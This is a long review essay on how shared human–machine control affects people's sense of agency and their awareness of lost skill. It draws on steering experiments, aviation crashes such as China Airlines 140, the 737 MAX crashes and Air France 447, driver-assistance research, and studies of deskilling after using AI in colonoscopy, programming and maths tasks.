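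The comparison still had some effect on how much control students felt. They did at least as well with help at a 400-millisecond delay as without help at a 100-millisecond delay, but they felt less in control.

The computer in this experiment cancelled mistakes but never steered. It was more like the robot that cancelled people's unhelpful pushes on a pendulum than a lane-keeping motor, which adds its own force. A cancelled turn is probably harder to notice than an unrequested one, especially if the person regretted pressing the key.

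Other experiments have varied whether people succeed without changing how they steer. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018), people guided a dot to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial was a success. People felt more in control after successes, although they had steered almost the same way in successful and failed trials. People can therefore infer how much control they had after the action is over.

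There is less support for the idea that people rely more on success when the comparison becomes unreliable. In *Am I in control?* (2025), Giersiepen, Heinrich and colleagues analysed 48 people steering a spaceship along a winding path, with varying amounts of random noise added to the controls. Participants then saw good, neutral or bad feedback, which the researchers had balanced in advance so that each kind appeared equally often. Good feedback raised felt control, and bad feedback lowered it by more. Cue integration predicts that feedback will matter more when the controls are noisy, but the effect of feedback did not depend on the difficulty of the task.

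### Looking for a delay

Wen's group later gave people a reason to watch the dot's responses. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017), they analysed data from 16 students who played a similar game with seven delays, from 0 to 480 milliseconds. After each trial, the students said whether the dot had responded late, then rated the extent to which their key presses had caused it to turn. The same kind of help as before ignored about 32% of key presses.

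With help, the students were less likely to notice the 480-millisecond delay. Doing well may therefore affect how people perceive timing, not just how they rate themselves afterwards. Ignored key presses alone don't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, the game had no target and ignored 32% of key presses at random. People noticed the longest delay about as often as when every key worked, and they reported a delay more often at most of the shorter ones.

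This time, however, help lowered felt control at four of the seven delays, including 0, and made no significant difference at the others. More than half of the students noticed that some of their commands had failed while the dot was heading for the target.

The researchers suggest that looking for delays drew the students' attention to individual key presses. They had also told the students to give a lower rating whenever they realised that some presses had not worked, which may explain part of the change. Either way, nearly the same help had opposite effects on how much control people felt in the two studies, apparently because the instructions differed. People in the earlier study may have been able to detect the computer's interventions but had no reason to look for them.

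### Supervising an autopilot

The best-known evidence that automation weakens the sense of agency comes from a task more like flying. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), 13 people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on its route, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. In one condition, the participant did all three. In the others, the computer chose the heading, chose and entered it, or did everything while the participant watched.

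Haggard points out that asking people whether they caused something can seem odd when nobody else could have done it, so researchers often add an indirect measure called intentional binding. People tend to judge the time between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when a similar movement is involuntary. A shorter estimate is therefore a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

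Berberian and colleagues had participants estimate the time between when the new heading was engaged and when a message showed whether it had resolved the conflict. The true interval was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. The estimates grew longer as the computer took over more steps, except at the shortest interval, where automation made no significant difference. Participants also gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. Longer estimates went with lower ratings, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84, though each correlation used only four points.

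With full automation, participants did not press a button and timed the interval from a light and a sound, which may have affected their estimates. But the other three conditions ended with the same button press, and the estimates still differed. People apparently felt less responsible for the result when they had not chosen the heading, even though they gave the final command.

### Hidden help and visible takeover

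These results seem to conflict with the 2015 dot experiment, where automation made people feel more in control. A possible explanation is that people feel more in control when they do not notice the help, and less when they see the computer take over. Berberian's participants could see which steps the computer had taken over, while most of Wen's students did not realise the computer was doing anything. But the tasks also differed in other ways. Wen's students steered the dot continuously, whereas Berberian's participants gave the aircraft one command and then waited.

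Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, kept the task the same and varied the amount of help. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The experimenters did not tell them that the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. This is equivalent to blending with a machine whose command is always right, so a 33% reduction corresponds to an assistance level (α) of 0.33. Participants rated their control and their own performance.

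| Assistance level (α) | Felt control, compared with no help | Rating of own performance, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Higher | Higher |
| 0.66 to 0.90 | No significant difference | Higher |
| 0.95 | Lower | Higher |
| 1 | Lower | Higher |

At an α of 0.90, people supplied a tenth of the command and felt roughly as much in control as when they did all the steering, though with 30 people the experiment could have missed a small drop. Their sense of control fell at 0.95 and above, even though nobody had told them about the help at any level. People may therefore feel less in control when they can detect the machine's work from the way the cursor moves, whether or not anyone has told them about it.

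The performance ratings kept rising, and people gave themselves some of their highest marks when α was 1 and the joystick did nothing. Ueda and colleagues treat these as ratings of how the tracking looked on the screen, and most participants probably understood the question that way. A driver who judges their own steering by how well the car keeps its lane would also be rating the result instead of their own contribution, with more serious consequences.

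In Ueda and colleagues' published sample recordings, the joystick followed the target less closely as the help increased. The cursor stayed near the centre, so people had little visible error to correct. They thought they were doing better while their own input was apparently getting worse, though this decline need not mean that they had lost any skill.

People can take credit for help even when they know about it. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which assistance raised felt control even though participants had instructions about it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (2014) describes a study by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people point at targets with a mouse, and the participants knew that the amount of help varied. Intentional binding persisted when the help was mild but weakened significantly at the medium and high levels.

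Someone can know that a machine is helping and still not know which corrections it made, so the contrast between hidden help and visible takeover is only partly right. A driver who switches on lane-keeping every morning is in this position, and Wen's students would have been too if the researchers had told them about the help.

A driver can also feel a motor through the steering wheel, whereas the people in these games had only a screen. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) suggests that touch makes help easier to notice, but not always. In the study, a robot helped people using a prosthetic hand respond when an object began to slip. This reduced their sense of agency, but by less when the robot waited 400 or 500 milliseconds, about as long as people took to react themselves. A few participants didn't notice help timed this way and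 reported high agency. They may have mistaken the robot's movements for their own. A steering motor that acts just when the driver would have acted could be similarly hard to notice.

### Deciding whose error it was

Taking credit for a machine's work could affect skill as well as confidence, because what people learn from an error depends on what they think caused it. Berniker and Kording, in *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (2008), give the example of someone whose stone doesn't go as far as expected. If the thrower decides the stone is heavy, they will throw it harder next time with either arm, but won't change how they move when they aren't holding it. If they decide their right arm is weak, they will put more effort into everything they do with that arm, but won't change how they use the left one.

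Berniker and Kording built a mathematical model that divides each error between the body and the world. It assigns more of the error to whichever is less certain, as long as a change there could explain the error. If a thrower already knows the stone's weight precisely, a short throw mostly changes their estimate of their arm. The model reproduced results from published experiments in which people learned to reach while a robot pushed their hand, while sitting in a rotating room, or with a weight strapped to their arm. It fitted best when it assumed that the body was more changeable than the world, and therefore attributed most errors to the body.

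This reasoning suggests how misattribution could impair skill in assisted steering. The driver in the blending example turned the wheel only 4 degrees on a bend that needed 10 and got round with the machine's help. If the driver credits the car, they learn that a small turn is enough in this car, and they will know to turn further in one without assistance. If they credit their own steering, they learn that about 4 degrees is right for that sort of bend and carry the habit into other cars. The opposite mistake could also do harm. *Credit Assignment during Movement Reinforcement Learning* reports the view that people are less likely to correct errors they probably did not cause, so drivers who blame the motor for their own drifting may not correct it.

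Neither effect would require confusion about the feeling of control. People learn how a tool responds, so after years with lane-keeping, a driver's predictions may already include the motor's contribution. The car then moves as the driver expects, and the comparator has no mismatch to detect. Ueda and colleagues leave open whether using an assisted tool overwrites what a person had learned about controlling it unassisted.

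One weakness of this argument is that learning may not follow what people consciously believe. *Simultaneous Processing of Information on Multiple Errors in Visuomotor Learning* describes an experiment in which people moved both hands but only one hand controlled a cursor. When the researchers rotated the cursor's path, both hands adapted, even though the participants knew that only one was involved. A driver might therefore learn the wrong turn despite understanding exactly what the motor does, or learn the right one while claiming all the credit. Ratings of control can't show which errors the nervous system attributes to the person's own movements.

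A stronger sense of control may help people learn. *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* (2021) describes several experiments in which people who felt more in control during training improved more. Researchers produced this feeling by, for example, letting people choose the order of their practice tasks. That gave them a real choice, so the benefit may not extend to people who feel in control because a machine fixes their mistakes without their noticing.

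Direct evidence on how people divide blame is limited. Kong, Zhou and colleagues (2017) noted in *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task* that there was little behavioural evidence on how learning about the body relates to learning about an object. Berniker and Kording simulated experiments in which something disturbed people's movements, but a machine that quietly improves movements may have different effects. The claim that misattribution impairs learning is therefore a reasonable prediction from the theory, but it has not been tested for assisted driving.

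### From a dot to driving skill

A higher rating of control can be accurate. Power steering makes a heavy car easier to control, and a driver who says so is right. Wen's students may have meant something similar when they gave the assisted dot a higher rating, because it went where they wanted more often. They misattributed the result only if they believed their own key presses had produced it, and the 2015 experiment did not include a question about this.

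A feeling of control is also different from a judgement of skill. A driver can feel fully in control of an assisted car and still know that they would steer worse without the assistance. Metcalfe's and Ueda's participants rated their performance in a round they had just played, including the machine's contribution. None of these experiments had people estimate how well they would do alone and then checked the estimate.

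Most of the participants were also young adults who had learned the game a few minutes earlier. An experienced driver already has an opinion of their steering, formed over thousands of miles and perhaps before lane-keeping existed. That opinion could make them less likely to take credit for the motor's work, because they remember what steering alone was like. It could also leave them confident in a skill they have lost, even if they correctly credit the motor for its work.

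To test whether people mistake the motor's skill for their own, an experiment could have them drive with the assistance on, predict how steadily they would steer without it, and then turn it off and drive again. If taking credit for the motor's work inflates people's opinion of their own steering, those who most overestimate their share of the corrections should also make the most optimistic predictions.

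## Where have pilots and drivers misread what the machine was doing?

The clearest cases come from aviation, because an airliner's recorders store the pilots' inputs and the automation's actions separately. In four crashes between 1994 and 2019, crews were wrong about what the automation was doing, or did not realize that it had stopped protecting them. Missing information and poor design contributed heavily. Lack of skill did too, but none of the crashes is clear evidence of atrophy, because nobody knows whether the same pilots would have done better earlier in their careers. There is less evidence about drivers, and most of it comes from simulators.

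### China Airlines 140

On the night of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards the runway at Nagoya. At about 1,000 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. Thrust rose and the plane levelled off above its approach path. The captain noticed and told the first officer to cancel the mode, but it stayed on. One of the pilots then switched on the autopilot, possibly to help them get back down to the path. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, which ran the official inquiry, could not establish which pilot did this (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 1996).

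The autopilot was still in go-around mode, so it steered for a climb while the first officer pushed the control column forward to descend. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot countered by tilting the front part of the tailplane, the stabiliser, the other way. Within the roughly 30 seconds that the autopilot was on, the stabiliser moved from about 5 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, so the pilots could not overcome it by pushing the column.

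For a while, the two surfaces partly cancelled each other out. According to the FAA's case study, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the first officer's pushing masked how far out of trim the plane was. As with the car in a crosswind, the plane's path showed only the combined effect of the person and the machine.

The first officer felt the column resisting strongly and tried to relieve the force with the trim switch, which does nothing while the autopilot is on. The indicators and wheels that show the stabiliser's position were on the console between the pilots, outside their view as they looked ahead and hard to read in the dark. The A300 also had a sound that warned of a moving stabiliser, but Airbus had silenced it whenever the autopilot was on, because British regulators had asked for less of it during automatic landings.

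In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode it stayed on, so that a pilot could override it if it malfunctioned. The commission thought the captain either did not realise the autopilot was on or believed the crew could safely keep overriding it, perhaps from experience on the Boeing 747.

The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the plane slowed, its stall protection automatically added full thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and decided to go around, and the plane climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

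The commission blamed a chain of causes, including a lever that pilots could easily trigger by accident, the missing warning, an unclear manual, the captain's late takeover and the crew's poor understanding of the automation. It also found that the airline's training had not necessarily been enough for such a complicated system. This suggests that the pilots never properly learned the system, though they may also have forgotten some of what they knew.

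Other crews had made the same mistake in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1985 incident, the pilots pushed the nose down while the autopilot was holding an altitude, and the plane pitched up to 24 degrees before they recovered. In 1993, Airbus recommended but did not require a modification that would have let a firm push on the controls disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines decided to wait until the computers needed repair. When several crews make the same mistake in the same aircraft, faded skill in one of them is a poor explanation. Better hand flying might not have helped much, because the longer a pilot held the plane down by hand, the further the autopilot moved the stabiliser.

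### The 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to raise the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down whenever a sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

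One faulty sensor could activate MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down trim system. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which this happened.

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did about the trim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered it several times, then switched off the electric trim and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
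| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered it more than 20 times, but the last few times only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered it twice, switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it on again | Crashed, killing 157 |

The two Lion Air flights used the same aircraft. After landing, the first captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain did not mention the details the next crew most needed, which were that the control column had been shaking to warn of a stall and that the first crew had switched off the electric trim.

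The flight manual and pilot training did not cover MCAS, and an alert that should have shown the two sensors disagreeing was not available on this plane. The crew of flight 610 could feel the column getting heavier and see the nose dropping, and could also have seen the trim wheel turning. They told controllers they had a "flight control problem", but did not identify it as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a checklist. They started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds instead.

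The captain kept the plane level by trimming the nose back up each time MCAS pushed it down, then handed control to the first officer without explaining that this trimming was necessary. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 46 kilograms of force but trimmed too little, and the plane dived.

Lack of skill probably mattered here, since one pilot coped with the same fault better than the other. But the first officer's training records contained several comments about difficulty handling the aircraft. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the official finding that weaknesses in manual handling, checklists and communication had appeared in training and then "reappeared during the accident flight". Because instructors had recorded the problem before the crash, it looks more like a skill the pilot never fully learned than one that had faded. It was only one of nine contributing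 factors, and an Indonesian investigator said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent.

Boeing misjudged what pilots would perceive. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the shaking control column and disagreeing instruments that a bad sensor also produces. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, immediately trim against it, and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from these assumptions. Passing such a test shows that a pilot can deal with an unwanted trim movement, but not that they can pick it out from several alarms.

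The Ethiopian crew had more information. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had by then ordered airlines to give 737 MAX pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted trim, but not formal training. The crew discussed and used the cutout switches, but the plane was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact. These would have been possible only with the switches back on. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again.

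Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the crash. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, a blog post, quotes the Ethiopian bureau's single probable cause, repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the plane by following existing procedures. It also called the bureau's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent airlines the information four months earlier. The recordings give some support to both sides. The crew found the right switches, which they would have been less likely to do with no idea of the cause. But they did not first trim the plane back to level, and knowing what a system does is different from having practised responding to it with the column shaking.

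### Air France 447

Automation worked against the pilots in the A300 and 737 MAX crashes, whereas the pilots of Air France flight 447 lost its help. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with two copilots at the controls and the captain on a rest break. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

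The copilot flying the plane made large sideways stick movements and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The other copilot said they had lost the speeds and called out the change of flight control law, then told him several times to descend. The plane climbed from 35,000 to 38,000 feet, losing speed, and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

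At one point, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. The pilots had plenty of information, but some of it was misleading. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display did so for up to 61 seconds. No instrument directly showed the angle of attack. The flight director's suggested control movements repeatedly disappeared and reappeared, and the BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe that their inputs were right.

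The stall warning's design was a further problem. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning stopped, although the plane was still deeply stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. This could easily have made lowering the nose seem wrong, though it was the correct action.

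The copilots had noticed the change to alternate law, but they may not have understood how it changed the effect of their stick inputs. In normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if a pilot pulls the stick fully back, whereas in alternate law the same pull can cause one. The BEA listed the difficulty of understanding this change among the possible reasons the crew ignored the stall warning. The control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded throughout the flight, so the computers were not overriding them.

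Gaps in skill are easier to find in this crash than in the others, but the BEA traced them largely to training. Neither copilot had practised hand flying at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height, and pilots in general had little exposure to stalls. Ordinary flights would not have provided that exposure, because the plane's protections are meant to keep it well away from a stall. The BEA found no convincing sign that airline training in general built or maintained the skills needed to recognise one. That criticism covers both never-skilling and atrophy, and the accident gives no way to tell them apart.

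The pilots' recent experience also doesn't establish whether they had lost a skill or never learned it. Before the outward flight to Rio, the copilot who was monitoring had not landed an A330 for more than eleven weeks, and the captain had made only three landings in the past month. The long-haul pilots who flew less precisely in European simulators had similarly little recent practice. But flight 447 got into trouble at cruising height, where even pilots who land often normally leave the flying to the autopilot. To blame atrophy, investigators would need evidence that these copilots had once handled the plane well at that height without automation, and their training suggests they had never practised it.

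### Do drivers notice the car's corrections?

Drivers seem able to tell when a car makes a large correction. In a simulator study by Yun and colleagues (2018), drivers reported feeling less in control with an assistance system than when driving manually, even though the system steered only when the car was leaving the road. In the dot-steering experiments, however, hidden help made people feel more in control. The most likely reason for the difference is that the drivers could easily detect the system's interventions.

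This is some evidence against the idea that drivers take credit for the machine's work. But a system that rescues a car at the edge of the road is very different from a motor that nudges the wheel continuously along a motorway. Two other experiments suggest that smoother help could have the opposite effect.

Tanimoto and colleagues (2017) had people operate a construction machine remotely while a computer combined their movements with an ideal path. The operators performed better and felt about as much in control as when they worked manually. When the computer steered towards the goal instead of assisting along the path, their sense of control fell sharply. Dewey and colleagues (2014) found that people who shared control of a cursor with a partner felt less in control than when they worked alone. A partner who helped in a predictable way raised the feeling again, even if the cursor's movements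 did not match their own. Neither experiment involved driving a car, but lane-centring is predictable and follows the path the driver already wants to take, so drivers may well count some of its corrections as their own.

A rating of control also can't show which corrections a driver noticed. To find out, researchers could log the driver's and the car's inputs, stop the simulator just after a correction and ask the driver which of them made it. Some stops should follow the driver's own corrections, since otherwise a driver who always answered "the car" would get a perfect score. The same test could cover automatic braking and stability control, which act briefly, often when the driver is too busy to pay attention to them.

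Questions during a drive interrupt the steering, which is one reason to prefer indirect measures of felt control. Intentional binding, which the autopilot experiment used, is hard to apply because it needs a gap between an action and its effect, and a car that responded late would be difficult to drive. Researchers could instead disturb the car slightly and see whether the driver corrects it. A driver who has mentally handed over the steering should be less likely to react. But a driver might also ignore the disturbance because they trust the system to deal with it, so the reaction is at best a rough guide to felt control.

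Wang and colleagues (2018) found that drivers' steering became less closely linked to where they were looking as the level of automation rose. In related work, drivers who relied more on the assistance handled lane changes differently, especially when the system failed. These findings suggest that assisted drivers were guiding the car less by what they saw, but do not show whether they realised it.

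### Knowing which assistance is on

A driver can fully understand a system and still be wrong about whether it is working. The pilot of Asiana 214 had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, and a driver might not notice that lane-keeping had shut off where the lane markings were faded. While the driver is steering well, the car behaves much the same with the system on or off, so the driver may not discover the mistake until the car next drifts.

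Drivers may also know which system is on but expect too much of it. Under the standard classification of driving automation, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task in suitable conditions and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. A good Level 2 system can feel to the driver like a Level 3 system.

In an experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), watching the road was not enough to prevent this kind of error. Reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and keep their eyes on the road, but some still did not stop the car from hitting an object in its path. They may have expected the car to avoid it. If so, they overestimated what the car could do. That is different from mistaking the car's steering for their own, which is the error that would hide a loss of skill.

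### Observers' praise and blame

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports an experiment in which Louis Longin and colleagues asked 940 people to judge a driver who used a warning device. The device was an AI assistant that spoke, an AI assistant that vibrated the steering wheel, or an instrument without AI. People insisted that the AI assistants were just tools, yet held them partly responsible for the outcome, which they did not do with the instrument. They gave the assistants more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel.

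These judgements came from observers, so they are not evidence that drivers themselves take or give away credit. They are also a poor guide to how much the driver and the AI each contributed, because they depended partly on whether the driver avoided a crash. An employer who judged a driver this way could credit the AI for a good record and still know no more about how well the driver steers.

### A wrong moment and a wrong self-assessment

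For about half a minute, the crew of China Airlines 140 did not understand what the autopilot was doing to the stabiliser. A good pilot whose skills are intact might make this kind of mistake in an unfamiliar aircraft. A driver who has slowly got worse over the years but believes they could still steer well unaided is making a different mistake. Even someone who has read every display correctly for a decade can overestimate how well they would do without the machine.

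The accidents are strong evidence that people misread what a machine is doing at a given moment, but almost no evidence about whether they misjudge their own unassisted skill over the long term. Investigators reconstructed what the crews did over a few minutes. They did not have the pilots' earlier estimates of that skill, or matching tests to compare them with. Gillen's simulator study, which found overconfident pilots, comes closer to providing the data for that comparison.

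The crews' mistakes also don't show shared control hiding a loss of skill, because that requires people to credit themselves with the machine's successes. None of these crews thought that things were going well because of their own flying. The first officer at Nagoya felt the column pushing back, the Lion Air crew reported a fault, and the Air France copilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected.

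Small misreadings could still add up and lead people to overestimate their skill. A driver who mistakes a few of the motor's corrections for their own on every trip has a little more reason each time to think they steer well, and nothing happens to contradict them. Accident investigators are unlikely to notice this, because the mistakes would happen on trips that end without an accident.

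## Is the loss harder to notice under shared control than with other kinds of help?

The loss is probably harder to notice under shared control, but the evidence is indirect. Under shared control, the driver and the motor turn the same wheel, and you can't tell from the car's path how much each of them did. Someone using an autopilot or a chatbot can see which part of the work the machine is doing, so they should more easily notice when their own part shrinks. Studies of AI advice give this idea only limited support. Some people who could see exactly what the machine had contributed still seem to have overrated themselves, and others knew they were relying on it too much but continued.

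### Feeling the motor through the wheel

For about ten years, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink staged a debate for their students about whether a car should share control with its driver or trade it. In the version de Winter and colleagues published, Abbink argues for haptic shared control, in which a motor pushes on the steering wheel or accelerator while the driver keeps hold of it. De Winter argues for traded control. Both can use the same software, which works out where the car should go and then either steers by itself or pushes on the wheel.

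Abbink's argument is partly about what drivers can notice. With traded control, they learn what the automation is doing from displays and warnings, and a small movement of the wheel usually switches it off. With haptic shared control, they can feel which way the motor is pushing the wheel. If it pulls towards the wrong lane line, they can resist without switching it off, and over time they learn its limits. Abbink also expects this to slow the loss of skill, because the driver never stops steering.

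The most striking evidence for this side is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who shared control kept the car in its lane, while all the drivers who had handed over the steering ran off the road. In another simulator study, on a road with mild curves, cars strayed less when driver and motor steered together than when either steered alone. The drivers must therefore have been contributing to the steering, which suggests that they were still getting some practice.

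Both results are about driving with the system on or just after it fails. They don't establish that drivers keep their skill over the years or know how much of it they have. Petermeijer, who weighed the two sides, thought there was little evidence even that drivers stay mentally engaged. A long-time user of such a system might keep their hands on the wheel and let their mind wander.

### When the driver can't feel it

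De Winter's most relevant objection is that drivers may often be unable to feel the motor. The force can be too weak to notice when they are close to the path it steers toward, or when they are holding the wheel loosely. They may then not know whether the system is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist relies on status lights to show this, along with warnings to keep their hands on the wheel.

If that is right, a driver can notice a single large error through the wheel much more easily than a slow decline. Drifting badly brings a firm push. But if the driver's steering gets slightly worse each year, the pushes get only slightly firmer, and the driver is unlikely to remember what they felt like three years ago. The driver may come to think of them as just the way the car handles.

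De Winter also points out how little haptic guidance improves steering. On a narrow road in one simulator study, drivers averaged 8.7 cm from the lane centre by themselves and 7.4 cm with guidance. This small difference could mean that the motor does very little, leaving drivers nearly all of their practice, or that it does a good deal while the drivers ease off. Drivers in that study did change how they drove, averaging 113 km/h with guidance and 106 km/h without it.

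De Winter argues that haptic guidance may also cause deskilling, and cites the guidance hypothesis. The long-term effects could even be worse than those of traded control, because the driver keeps switching between manual driving and a car whose steering feels different. De Winter calls the opposite view "entirely speculative", which is fair, but the argument for deskilling is speculative too.

The rest of de Winter's case is mostly about safety. One calculation uses results from a simulator in which drivers had to swerve to avoid a pedestrian. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of such emergencies, de Winter estimates 10 collisions per 1,000 when it steers alone, 55 when it guides the driver strongly, and 228 when it guides the driver weakly. This is a good argument for letting the car take over in emergencies, but it has little bearing on skill, because hardly anyone regularly practices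 emergency swerves anyway.

Petermeijer and two colleagues conclude that traded control suits simple conditions, where the car can give plenty of warning before handing back control, and shared control suits conditions where the automation's limits are harder to predict. They also note that few studies have compared the two directly. In one that did, on a test track, the same algorithm steered the car too close to a parked car under both kinds of control. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control steered against its force and left it on. Drivers preferred shared control, but that isn't evidence that it gave them a better idea of their own ability.

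### Taking a turn

One clear advantage of traded control is that the driver makes every steering movement after taking over, which makes a loss of skill easier to notice. If they weave on a quiet, straight road, they have good reason to think they are rusty.

They learn this only if they take a turn, though, and they have fewer reasons to when the system is more reliable. Gillen's pilots knew when the autopilot was flying, but as a group they were still overconfident about flying on basic instruments. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a similar problem among accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team found that when the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accountants presumably knew the software was doing those tasks, but while it worked they had little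 occasion to find out whether they still could.

### Markers on a screen

AI that gives advice differs from both arrangements because it makes a suggestion and the person decides what to do. People can often read the suggestion, which in principle should make it easy to tell their own work from the AI's.

The colonoscopy study suggests that the loss may not be harder to notice under shared control. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that doctors detected fewer adenomas without AI once they were using it on other days. Each of these Polish doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and the AI flagged possible adenomas on the screen in real time. The study compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, covering 1,443 patients at four centres. The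 detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

This rate depends heavily on the mix of patients. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Even when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds were 31% lower after the AI was introduced. However, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might be involved.

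Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a change in effort or attention might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

Detection rates can't show whether the doctors noticed the decline, but noticing it would have been difficult. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually sees nothing wrong at the time. A drop from finding adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients to finding them in 22 is also hard to spot without keeping count. Working with AI would not have helped much either, because when a marker appears on the screen, the doctor knows that the machine has found something but not whether they would have found it themselves a second later.

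Scientific American reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But people can worry without having lost anything, so general worry is a poor substitute for knowing one's own detection rate.

### Programmers with a chatbot

A chatbot's contribution is even easier to see, because it leaves a written record. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. The assistant could write all the code if asked, but the programmers who had it were not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors in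 code.

Because the library was new to everyone, this was missed learning rather than atrophy. The assisted programmers were at least partly aware of it. They rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some commented that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these answers after the quiz, which may have shown them what they had missed. If Shen and Tamkin had asked before the quiz, when all the assisted programmers had finished two tasks, the programmers might have rated their learning higher.

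Seeing the AI's work also didn't guarantee learning from it. Six programmers had the assistant write the code and could see that code on the screen. The four who only had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the two who then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. Only the second group seems to have understood the code, but the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so this is weak evidence.

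### Ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, people worked on fraction problems, and some could use a chatbot that already had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension instead. People could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

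| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could meet this threshold by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this flaw by testing everyone without help first. The difference shrank, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

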